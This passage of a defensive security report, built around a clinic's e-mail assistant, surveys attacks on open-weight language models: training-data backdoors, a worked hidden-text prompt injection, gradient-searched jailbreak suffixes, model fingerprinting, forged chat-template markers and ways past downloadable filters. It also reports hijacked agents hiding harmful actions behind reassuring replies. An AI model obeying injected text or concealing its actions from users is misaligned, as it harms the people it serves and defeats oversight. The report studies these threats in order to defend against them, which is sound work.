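Such a comparison is useless if the original developer's model already contains the backdoor. Cable and Black's idea of training on public data could help here. The strong form of the claim is that open data and training code would let outsiders rule out backdoors.

Open data helps. If a deployer sees a model react strangely to a phrase, an auditor can search the data for that phrase, find the documents responsible and identify other models trained on them. An auditor can also look for known kinds of poison. Hu and colleagues tested documents that imitate a conversation in which an assistant runs the malicious command. These documents are fairly conspicuous, but they were also much less effective. With the file-path trigger, they succeeded on 3.2% of prompts in the largest model.

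The more effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine repair, so an auditor could read one without seeing anything wrong. There is also too much text to read. In the experiment with 2,500 poisoned documents, the poisoned text made up one part in 200,000 of the data. If those documents were of average length, an auditor who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. An automatic filter can check all the data, but it would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, since a small remainder may be enough to train in the behaviour. In the German experiment, no individual example was suspicious, because the behaviour came from a combination of harmless-looking lists.

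An auditor who also had the training code could in principle repeat the training and check that it produces the published weights. This would expose a developer who had secretly used other data. But repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run, and small differences in arithmetic between machines, like those CertiK found, can prevent an exact match. Even a perfect match would not rule out the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because a dishonest developer could have chosen the random numbers used in training. Ruling that out would require the developer to take the numbers from a public source that nobody can manipulate.

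Open data makes some backdoors easier to find and trace, but it cannot rule them out. It also covers only the original developer's training, so a repackager's later changes, such as ProjectDiscovery's 125 poisoned examples, would not appear in anything the developer published. Hu and colleagues conclude that, because nobody can guarantee clean data, it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. At the clinic, a rule that each e-mail can cancel only the sender's own appointment would work even if nobody found the trigger.

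## Hostile text in the input and unsafe use of the output

An attacker may be able to wreck the clinic's calendar with just a well-written e-mail, even if the weights contain no backdoor, because the assistant reads whatever strangers send and can change appointments.

### One hostile e-mail

Suppose a stranger e-mails the clinic to ask about opening hours. Further down, the stranger poses as the clinic's IT support and asks the assistant, in white text on a white background, to clear Friday's calendar.

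1. The application fetches the e-mail and strips the formatting, so the hidden note becomes ordinary text.
2. The chat template places this text after the clinic's instructions, and the model reads everything as one sequence.
3. The model writes a request for the calendar tool to cancel Friday's appointments.
4. The application receives a correctly formed request and carries it out with the clinic's password.
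5. The model answers the question about opening hours. A receptionist who reads only that reply notices nothing.

This is called prompt injection. When the hostile text is in material that an agent reads while working, such as e-mails, websites or code, researchers also call it indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US standards agency NIST.

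A jailbreak is a different attack, in which the user gets the model to break its safety rules, for instance to write malware. Many tests mix the two attacks, which makes their results harder to apply to a product like the clinic's.

### Why models obey the wrong text

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A program can send a database the command "find the patient with this name" first and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, and it calculates the probability of the next token from the whole sequence, including the stranger's e-mail. The chat template's markers show where the e-mail begins, but they are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them. Training can make the model favour the clinic's instructions, but nothing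 in the calculation stops the e-mail from affecting which tool the model requests.

The clinic also wants the assistant to act on some instructions in outsiders' e-mails, such as "Please move my appointment to Thursday." The note about Friday is illegitimate because its author has no authority over other people's appointments, and the model has to judge this from text that the attacker partly wrote.

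*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The attempts succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

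The most successful strategies imitated parts of the conversation that the model normally trusts, such as its own reasoning or the markers around a message. One template told the model that it was inside a simulation and, with small changes, worked in 21 of the scenarios and on nine models. According to the paper, this suggests that models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions.

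Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. The clinic's attacker would usually know less, but can send many e-mails for free. If the attempts were independent, a hundred of them would have a 39% chance of at least one success at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, and over 99% at 4.8%, the rate for the open-weight model Kimi K2. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are rough, but a low success rate per attempt protects the clinic much less than it seems to.

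### The US government's hijacking tests

CAISI's best-known comparison, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the hijacking tests, agents working on a user's task in a simulated environment came across malicious instructions meant to divert them.

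Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on login details. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports a 48% rate for phishing e-mails with V3.1. On a separate jailbreak test, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

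The evaluation compares models from one Chinese developer with models from two American ones. It does not separate open-weight models from closed ones, because gpt-oss is also open-weight, though people often cite the results as evidence against open weights. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights instead of using the company's own service. The tests therefore excluded any filters that DeepSeek runs on its service.

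A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which the agent handles e-mails, calendar events and documents, a setting close to the clinic's. For each model, the testers used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, as an attacker would, and a different set to measure it. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

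The testers then used an automated system that kept trying new attacks and adapting them to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This test covered only one malicious task and one route into the agent, so the ranking is less certain than the result for public attacks.

CAISI's later work gives little evidence of whether DeepSeek has caught up. CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost in April but did not test it for hijacking, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute focused on the model's skill at cyberattacks.

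GLM-5.2 also scored worse on an index from the security company F5 that combines prompt injection and jailbreaks. In July 2026 it scored 46.58, compared with 81.13 for the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. A model can be hard to hijack through prompt injection but fairly easy to jailbreak, so a combined score is a poor guide for a clinic that is mainly worried about prompt injection.

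### Cisco's test of long conversations

The highest figure in this debate, 92.78%, comes from *Death by a Thousand Prompts* by Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025). They tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 separate hostile prompts. In the multi-turn test, another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, conducted conversations of about five to ten turns and adapted its approach to the answers. For example, it might start with harmless questions and gradually become more specific.

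| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how strongly each developer emphasised safety, which is plausible for some of the models. But Gemma-3-1B-IT has only a billion parameters, so it may sometimes have been unable to produce the harmful content rather than refusing to.

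The test mostly measured jailbreaks by a user, so 92.78% is not the chance that a stranger's e-mail would hijack an agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, judged whether each attack had worked. Cisco tested no closed models, so the results can't show that open-weight models are worse.

If a clinic's e-mail assistant keeps the whole correspondence with each patient in its input, a hostile sender can build up an attack over several e-mails. As a precaution, the application could process each message without the earlier ones, though patients would then have to repeat themselves.

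### The model and the missing filters

Downloaded weights include the developer's safety training but not its filters and monitoring, so comparisons of open-weight and closed models often measure the effects of training and safeguards together. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models ran with their providers' safeguards on, while the open-weight models had no added safeguards. This fairly compares what customers receive, but it doesn't show whether a worse result comes from the model itself or from the lack of filters.

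The competition comes closer to separating them, because Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch such filters off. The Claude and GPT-5 models still did better than the open-weight ones. Attackers succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it was tested in, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37. Missing filters therefore can't explain the whole gap.

The developer's training methods seem to affect a model's resistance to these attacks more than whether its weights are public. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, 53% worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier, against 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Training also seems to matter more than general ability, which correlated only weakly with resistance.

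Later tests show large differences among open-weight models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in documents that models had to use to write compliance paperwork. *ContextLure* (2026) exploits the harmless conversation before an attack, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with an agent's existing task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the developer Reflection's results for its own open-weight model.

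| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Kimi K2: 4.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: 83.8% to 89.7% | Claude Sonnet 5: 10.7%; GPT-4o: 55.8% |
| *ContextLure* | GLM-5.1: 11.2%; DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 41.1% | Not compared here |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5: 7.5% to 17.5%, with and without defensive prompts | Not compared here |
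| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam: 3.1%; GPT-OSS-120B: 32.5% | Not compared here |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because each test used its own attacks. The choice of attack alone can change the result. A benchmark's standard attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash 23.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for ContextLure's.

The row with the small models matters most to the clinic, whose model is the same size. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the three open-weight models are older and much smaller than Claude Sonnet 5, and the comparison can't separate the effect of open weights from the effects of age and size. This hardly matters for the contractor, because a model that fits on one graphics card is likely to be small, and the small models in this test followed most of the injected instructions.

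### When the application trusts the answer

Hostile text can also pass through the model and harm the software that receives its output. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the risks of language models with familiar weaknesses of web applications. Three of these could easily occur at the clinic.

- A database. Suppose the model writes the full query that looks up a patient. A hostile e-mail could lead it to write a query that returns every patient or deletes records. Web developers have long dealt with this problem under the name SQL injection. The application should keep a fixed query with a blank for the name and let the model fill in only the blank.
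- A web page. The assistant might summarise e-mails on a page for staff. If the page treats the summary as web code, a script inside it can run in the receptionist's browser and use the receptionist's login. This is cross-site scripting. The page should display the summary as plain text, without loading pictures from addresses that the model supplies, since such an address can carry patient data to an attacker's server.
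- A shell, the program that accepts typed commands for the operating system. If the application pastes the model's answer into a command, a few special characters can add another command. The application should start one fixed program and pass the answer as a separate value, or avoid the shell.

All three repairs work even if the attacker fully controls the model's output, and they take a competent programmer perhaps a few hours. Applications built on closed models need them just as much. Coding agents are harder to protect because they need a shell to work, but they can run on a disposable machine that holds no passwords.

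Chang and colleagues go further and advise against using a model's output to automate services that affect security. Taken literally, that advice would rule out the clinic's calendar tool and most agents.

### Packages that do not exist

If the contractor uses a coding model to write the clinic's application, the model's output can also introduce malware. Programmers install ready-made packages by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes suggest plausible names for packages that don't exist. An attacker can collect such names by questioning a model, register one and upload malware under it. The next programmer who follows the model's suggestion installs the malware. This attack, called slopsquatting, doesn't require the attacker to contact the victim.

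Spracklen and colleagues first measured the problem at scale, with 576,000 code samples from 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five newer models and checked the names against the live registries. The rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

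The gap between open and closed models has therefore disappeared among the largest models, but evidence from a single large model can't show that the same is true of the small ones people run on their own machines.

Attackers have used few of the invented package names so far. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of them within six months, not necessarily maliciously. But at least 23 of the names had previously hosted malware that the registries removed, and someone registered another with malware after the test. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several models.

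Checking that a package exists before installing it is not a sufficient safeguard. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small local models, partly with prompts designed to provoke mistakes, and found that half of the invented names already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Churilov's count of invented names excludes any that existed before the model produced them, so his rates probably understate the danger. A list of approved packages avoids the problem, but somebody has to review each new package, which is manageable for the clinic's small application and tedious for a large software team.

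### Training, warnings and filters

Some developers now train models specifically to resist injection. Reflection included injected instructions and dangerous tool requests in Beam's safety training, which may explain part of Beam's tenfold advantage over GPT-OSS-120B. But SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model that Meta trained to resist injection, was still generally weaker in the competition than the Claude and GPT models.

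Deployers can do something similar by adding a few sentences to their standing instructions that tell the model to treat e-mails as information, not as orders. In Reflection's tests, a short defensive prompt reduced the attack success rate from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, while usefulness fell by about one percentage point.

The warning doesn't work as well on every model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a warning on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The estimated chance that at least one of ten attacks would succeed fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%. A model this small may be unable to follow the warning. Counting ten attempts also makes any defence look weaker. Even if each attempt had only a 5.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed would be about 41%. The clinic should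 include the warning, but it would have to test its own model to learn how much the warning helps.

Deployers of open-weight models can install filters that check for hostile text before it reaches the model, or for suspicious answers afterwards. But attackers can adapt to these defences. Chang and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who tailored attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. If a filter is easy to download, attackers can study it and practise against it before they write to the clinic.

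False alarms are another drawback. If the clinic receives 100 genuine e-mails a day and its filter wrongly stops 2% of them, two patients a day wait for a receptionist to release their messages. The clinic can manage that if somebody checks the quarantine folder, but one of the two patients may have an urgent problem.

Monitoring is harder to replace. A closed provider can notice the same attack against many customers and block it for everyone, whereas the clinic sees only its own mail. The clinic also can't detect attacks by counting refusals. On the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average, and no model openly refused in more than 1% of them. The clinic would do better to log every tool request and watch for unusual patterns, such as a sudden run of cancellations. It could also limit how many e-mails the assistant accepts from one sender, which gives an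 attacker fewer attempts.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Nobody can make a model ignore every hostile instruction, so it is more dependable to design the application on the assumption that some will succeed. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires. The clinic's assistant needs only the free appointment times. If the calendar tool returns those times without the names of people who booked the others, a hijacked assistant can't reveal the names.

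The application can ask a person to approve riskier actions. If the assistant proposes 50 changes a day and a receptionist spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes about 12 minutes a day. But people who approve 50 harmless requests a day tend to stop reading them, so it would be better to ask only about unusual changes. The approval screen should show the actual tool request, not the model's description of it, because many hijacked models in the competition gave users a reassuring account of what they had done.

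A stricter method, taint tracking, labels data from outsiders and keeps the label attached as the data moves through the program. The application can then refuse to let labelled text choose a recipient or start a payment. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* combines taint tracking with fixed rules and human approval. In its simulations, attackers succeeded within ten attempts 30.7% of the time against one version of the protection and 7.7% against another. The lower rate rose to 23.1% when the simulation assumed a compromised model. All three rates are much lower than the 99.5% for the warning alone, but the study did not test these outer layers with a real model.

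Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do next. One is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. One model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program. Another reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only supply values such as a date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values against rules before using a tool.

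At the clinic, the program could follow the same steps for every e-mail. It would find the requested date, look up the sender's appointment, and move it if the new time is free. The white text might change the date, but it couldn't add a step that clears Friday.

This design is less flexible. A mother might write, "If my son's appointment is on the same day, move both, otherwise leave mine alone." The right steps depend on the e-mail itself, and a fixed program can't handle a case that its author didn't foresee, so a receptionist would have to do it. Running two models also takes more computing time, and somebody has to write and maintain the rules. For a clinic with an absent contractor, the rules are probably the bigger obstacle.

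### What a willing deployer still cannot prevent

These measures support the agencies' view that harm is easier to prevent when the deployer wants to prevent it, at least for harmful actions that a rule can describe. The available weights and training methods still limit how resistant the clinic can make its model. It can choose a better model, but the published tests mostly cover models too large for its graphics card, and none covers its combination of 4-bit weights and adapter.

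Rules also can't protect an output whose purpose is to reflect what an outsider wrote. Suppose the assistant summarises patients' e-mails for a doctor, and a patient forwards a letter from an online pharmacy that contains a hidden instruction to leave out any mention of side effects. The resulting summary is short and polite, but it omits the side effects. The assistant has called no tool and broken no rule about permissions. Another model could compare the summary with the letter, but it would read the same hidden instruction and might follow it too. The doctor could catch the omission by reading the original letter, but the clinic installed the assistant to save the doctor from having to do that.

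## Attackers who can practise on their own copy of the model

Whoever hid the instruction in the pharmacy's letter could have tested hundreds of versions before sending one. The clinic's model is on a public hub, so an attacker can download it, write a plausible set of clinic instructions and test hostile letters without anybody seeing them. If the clinic used a closed model, the attacker would have to run those tests on the provider's machines, paying for each one, and the provider might notice a pattern and close the account.

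The attacker also gets white-box access to the weights and internal calculations. This weakens the agencies' argument a little, because a willing deployer who leaves the developer's safety training in place is relying on a protection that attackers can study for as long as they like.

### Searching with the weights

A person who writes hostile text by hand has to guess what will work. A computer with access to the weights can search for it, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed. They attached extra tokens to a forbidden request and looked for tokens that made the model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree usually carries on. The search tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

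L = −log p(agreeing opening | request and extra tokens)

L is about 9.2 if the agreeing opening has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and about 0.7 if the probability is one half.

Trying every possibility would be very slow, because with 20 extra tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to replace just one token. But anyone who has the weights, unlike an outsider who sees only the model's answers, can calculate the gradient, which estimates how much each replacement would raise or lower L. The search then tests only some of the most promising replacements, keeps the best and starts again.

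This method produced harmful answers to 99 of 100 test requests on Vicuna, an early open-weight model. Attacks built on open models also worked on closed ones, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

These were jailbreaks, but the same kind of search works for prompt injection, which matters more to the clinic. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents such as Claude Code to improve the search algorithms. The best new algorithm made SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist injection, output a word of the attacker's choice in every test, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%. Getting a model to print one word is easier than getting it to use a calendar tool correctly. Still, a model that resists ordinary injections may do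 much worse against an attacker who has its weights.

### From the public model to the clinic's version

The clinic's attacker can download the public model but not the contractor's adapter. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection such private changes give. The researchers fine-tuned eight public models, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, for five tasks each, including mathematics and programming. The simulated attacker knew which public model the target came from but could not send the target any questions.

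The attacker fine-tuned some practice versions of the public model and recorded which jailbreaks still worked on them. These jailbreaks produced recognisable patterns in the public model's internal activity, which the attacker could use to search for similar jailbreaks. On average, 62.6% to 89.0% of the attacks worked on the unseen versions, depending on the public model. With Zou and colleagues' older method, 9.4% to 39.6% worked when the attacker used the public model to create the attack text and reused it unchanged.

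Tan and colleagues also checked other common ways of changing a model, using versions fine-tuned on general instructions:

| Private version | Attack success across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 16-bit weights | 62% to 83% |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | 66% to 85% |
| Fine-tuning, then 4-bit weights | 57% to 82% |
| Further training on human preferences | 54% to 76% |

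The clinic combines an adapter with 4-bit weights. The study tested the two separately, but neither seems to offer much protection. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the attacks were again jailbreaks, so these rates don't show how often a hostile e-mail would clear a calendar.

Attacks developed on open-weight models have become harder to transfer to the strongest closed models. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), a version of the 2023 method succeeded 31.33% of the time on GPT-4.1 but never on GPT-5. The best new method succeeded 18.67% of the time on GPT-5. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports 82% success on the old GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. But *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports 70% to 77% success against targets that include GPT-5.4-Nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The gap may exist because these are small,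 cheap models and the study used different test requests. These results support NTIA's 2024 warning that experiments on open weights could reveal ways to attack closed models, though the danger varies greatly between models.

### Finding out which model a product uses

To practise on the right model, an attacker has to know which one the clinic runs. Asking the assistant is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that many models name the wrong maker, often because they learned from another company's model. A deployer can also tell a model to give a false name.

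Models differ more reliably in how they refuse, phrase things and react to odd input. Pasquini and colleagues trained a classifier on the answers of 42 models under many different system prompts. It identified the right model about 95% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three.

Newer methods identify models using less conspicuous questions. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) lets a website identify the model behind a visiting agent by disguising multiple-choice questions as a check for robots. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20. Using ten such questions, the method identified 25 models with 99.0% accuracy.

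Standing instructions do little to hide which model an application uses. *Forty Questions* (2026) asked models with such instructions 31 questions, four times each, and identified the right model among 94 in 91% to 94% of cases. Closely related models are harder to tell apart. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) put LLMmap's eight questions to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and features such as refusal style did not distinguish them.

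An attacker may not need to identify the exact model behind an application, because related models often share weaknesses. Even when Tan and colleagues built attacks on the wrong public model, more than 60% of the attacks succeeded for many pairs of models.

At the clinic, asking eight questions might take eight e-mails. An assistant that writes only about appointments would reveal less than a general chatbot, so these accuracy figures are probably too high for it. But attackers do look for this information. In June 2026 the security company Zenity Labs reported campaigns scanning the internet for exposed model servers and probing them to find out which models they ran.

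### Imitating the clinic's own instructions

The chat template is public too, so an attacker can look up the spelling of the reserved tokens it uses as markers and type them into an e-mail. Unless the application prevents it, the tokenizer may turn the typed text into the real reserved tokens, and the model then receives what looks like a new message from the clinic. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) examined the tokenizers of 256 popular chat models and found that all of them allowed this.

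Deployers can set the tokenizer to treat typed markers as ordinary text, but this setting covers only the markers that the model's developer has labelled as special. With it on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still let attackers forge some markers, most often those around tool requests, tool results and the model's reasoning.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much the real tokens help an attacker. They hid forged system messages, which imitate the deployer's standing instructions, in the results that a tool returned to an agent. Encoding the messages' markers as ordinary text instead of real tokens, with the text unchanged, reduced the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. For the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, it fell by only 8 points, because the model's reasoning picked up the forged message from the wording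 alone.

Forged markers can also make a model ignore a written warning. When Yang and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to treat the user's text as data, a plain injection worked 4.1% of the time, but one with forged markers worked 98.3%. Their remedy is to encode outsiders' text with a tokenizer that cannot produce the reserved tokens. This reduced the success rate of forged markers to 50.0% and left accuracy on normal tasks almost unchanged. The remaining attacks succeeded because a model can also treat ordinary text that looks like a message boundary as a real one.

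Closed models have the same weakness. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, placed imitation user messages requesting harmless tasks in tool results. All the models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, carried out these tasks more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. Keeping a template secret would not prevent imitation, although a public template makes it easier.

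### Filters that anyone can download

If the clinic adds a free filter model to screen its e-mail, the attacker can download the filter too. *Claudini*'s agents attacked gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight filter from OpenAI that judges messages against a written policy. Their best method got 80% of 40 harmful requests past it, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

Knowing how a model was trained can also help an attacker get around it. *Catching Prompt Guard Off Guard* describes how researchers at Zenity Labs found a way around Meta's filter Prompt Guard 2 by studying how Meta had trained it. Meta classed their report as "informative".

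Published test scores can make filters look better than they are. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public filters on 1,445 prompts. The best filter was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public tests but only 33.8% of new ones, possibly because it had seen the public prompts in training. An attacker who writes new prompts may therefore not need the filter's weights. Commercial filters aren't necessarily safer. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found ways to evade detection in tests of six systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield.

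### One attack on many products

Tan and colleagues point out that a weakness in a public model could expose a whole family of products, including some that nobody has built yet. This changes what an attack is worth. Suppose that it costs F to develop an attack on a downloaded model and v to use it on each product. The cost per product for n products is then

F/n + v.

If F were $5,000 and v were $5 (both invented numbers), attacking one clinic would cost $5,005, which is a lot to spend on ruining one calendar. Attacking 1,000 clinics would cost $10 each, which might be worthwhile for a criminal who demands money from all of them.

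The calculation holds only if the same attack works everywhere. If it works on only a fifth of the products, each success costs $50. If the attacker has to spend $500 adapting it to each product's tools and rules, each success costs at least $500, however many products there are. Differences between products therefore protect them more against attacks that misuse a particular tool than against attacks that only make a model write something offensive. A company that sells the same assistant to hundreds of clinics gives them almost none of this protection.

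The same calculation applies to products that share a closed model, except that the provider may limit n by blocking the attack for all of them.

### The same tests for defenders

Openness also lets far more people look for flaws, as NTIA notes, and they can use the same methods as attackers. *Claudini*, whose code is public, argues that any new defence should at least be tested against automated attacks of this kind. These attacks need only modest computing power. Each one on the OpenAI filter was allowed 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations, which would take about 50 minutes on a graphics card that sustained 100 trillion calculations a second.

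Unlike the attacker, the clinic's contractor can test the exact version in use, including the adapter and the clinic's instructions. This could reveal a weakness that the public model does not have. The contractor probably couldn't repair the weights, but could choose a different model or restrict what the calendar tool accepts.

White-box access also makes some defences possible. Edelman and colleagues trained a simple detector that uses a model's internal activity to estimate who the model treats as the author of each piece of text. If the model treats part of a tool result as a user's message, the detector raises an alarm. In their tests, the detector separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly. With a closed model, only the provider could add such a detector.

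### Hiding, retraining and layering

The clinic loses nothing by keeping the model's name off its website, but stronger measures to hide it are less attractive. Pasquini and colleagues detected two kinds of revealing answer and replaced them, which cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The accuracy recovered when the attacker switched to other questions. Blocking those as well would eventually make the assistant useless, because an attacker can identify the model even from ordinary questions by asking enough of them.

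Retraining helps only if it deals with the weaknesses inherited from the public model. Tan and colleagues tried six existing defences on four models, including extra training on refusals and a filter for unnatural text. Even the most effective defence for each model left attack success rates of 47% to 67%. Their own defence secretly rearranges the public model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers, so that the attacker's knowledge of its internal activity no longer applies. This lowered the rates to between 18% and 31%, but the defence depends on the deployer keeping the altered weights private.

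Speech recognition provides similar evidence. *TransferBreaker* (2026) trained fine-tuned models specifically to resist attacks built on their public base model. Under such attacks, the models made an average of 27.8 errors per 100 words, compared with 42.8 after standard defensive training. When the attacker adapted to the new defence, the figure rose to 43.1.

Layered checks stop simple attacks well. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with one filter before it and another after it. With the best filters, none of the simple attacks got a clearly harmful answer, but an attack that defeated the layers one at a time succeeded for 71% of requests. When developed on a substitute system, with no practice on the real one, this attack still succeeded for 33%. The filters also blocked 15% of harmless requests, more than most products could accept, so filters in a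 real product would probably be weaker.

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to keep their filters unpublished or to tune them on private data. The clinic could tune a public filter on its own e-mail, but Tan and colleagues' results suggest that some of the original weaknesses would remain. Limits on the calendar tool hold no matter how much the attacker has practised. The 71% attack also relied on knowing which layer had refused each attempt. The clinic can hide this by replying that a receptionist will be in touch, whichever layer stopped the e-mail.

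## Protections lost when a deployer fine-tunes or compresses a model

The clinic's contractor trained an adapter on old appointment letters and runs the model in 4 bits. Either change could have weakened the model's safety training and made the assistant easier to attack. According to Markovic, a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while its performance on tasks stays intact. Some deployers remove protections they want without noticing, contrary to the agencies' assumption that they will leave them in place.

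### Harmless training data and lost refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They then sent each model 330 requests that the developers' policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through a collection called Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The problem isn't specific to open weights, since GPT-3.5 is a closed model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's service.

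The effect can be larger in newer models, but it depends heavily on the method. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models from 2024 on Alpaca examples. The table shows how many harmful requests each model answered and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
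|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6 | 7.3% | 74.3 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 | 63.6% | 69.7 |
| LoRA adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 | 4.5% | 74.2 |
| LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 | 9.1% | 71.7 |

Training all the weights on 100 examples also lowered Llama's general-knowledge score by nearly 14 points, so a careful developer might have noticed that something was wrong. The Llama adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying, because the model's score fell by only about 3 points and it still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. The same training barely affected Qwen.

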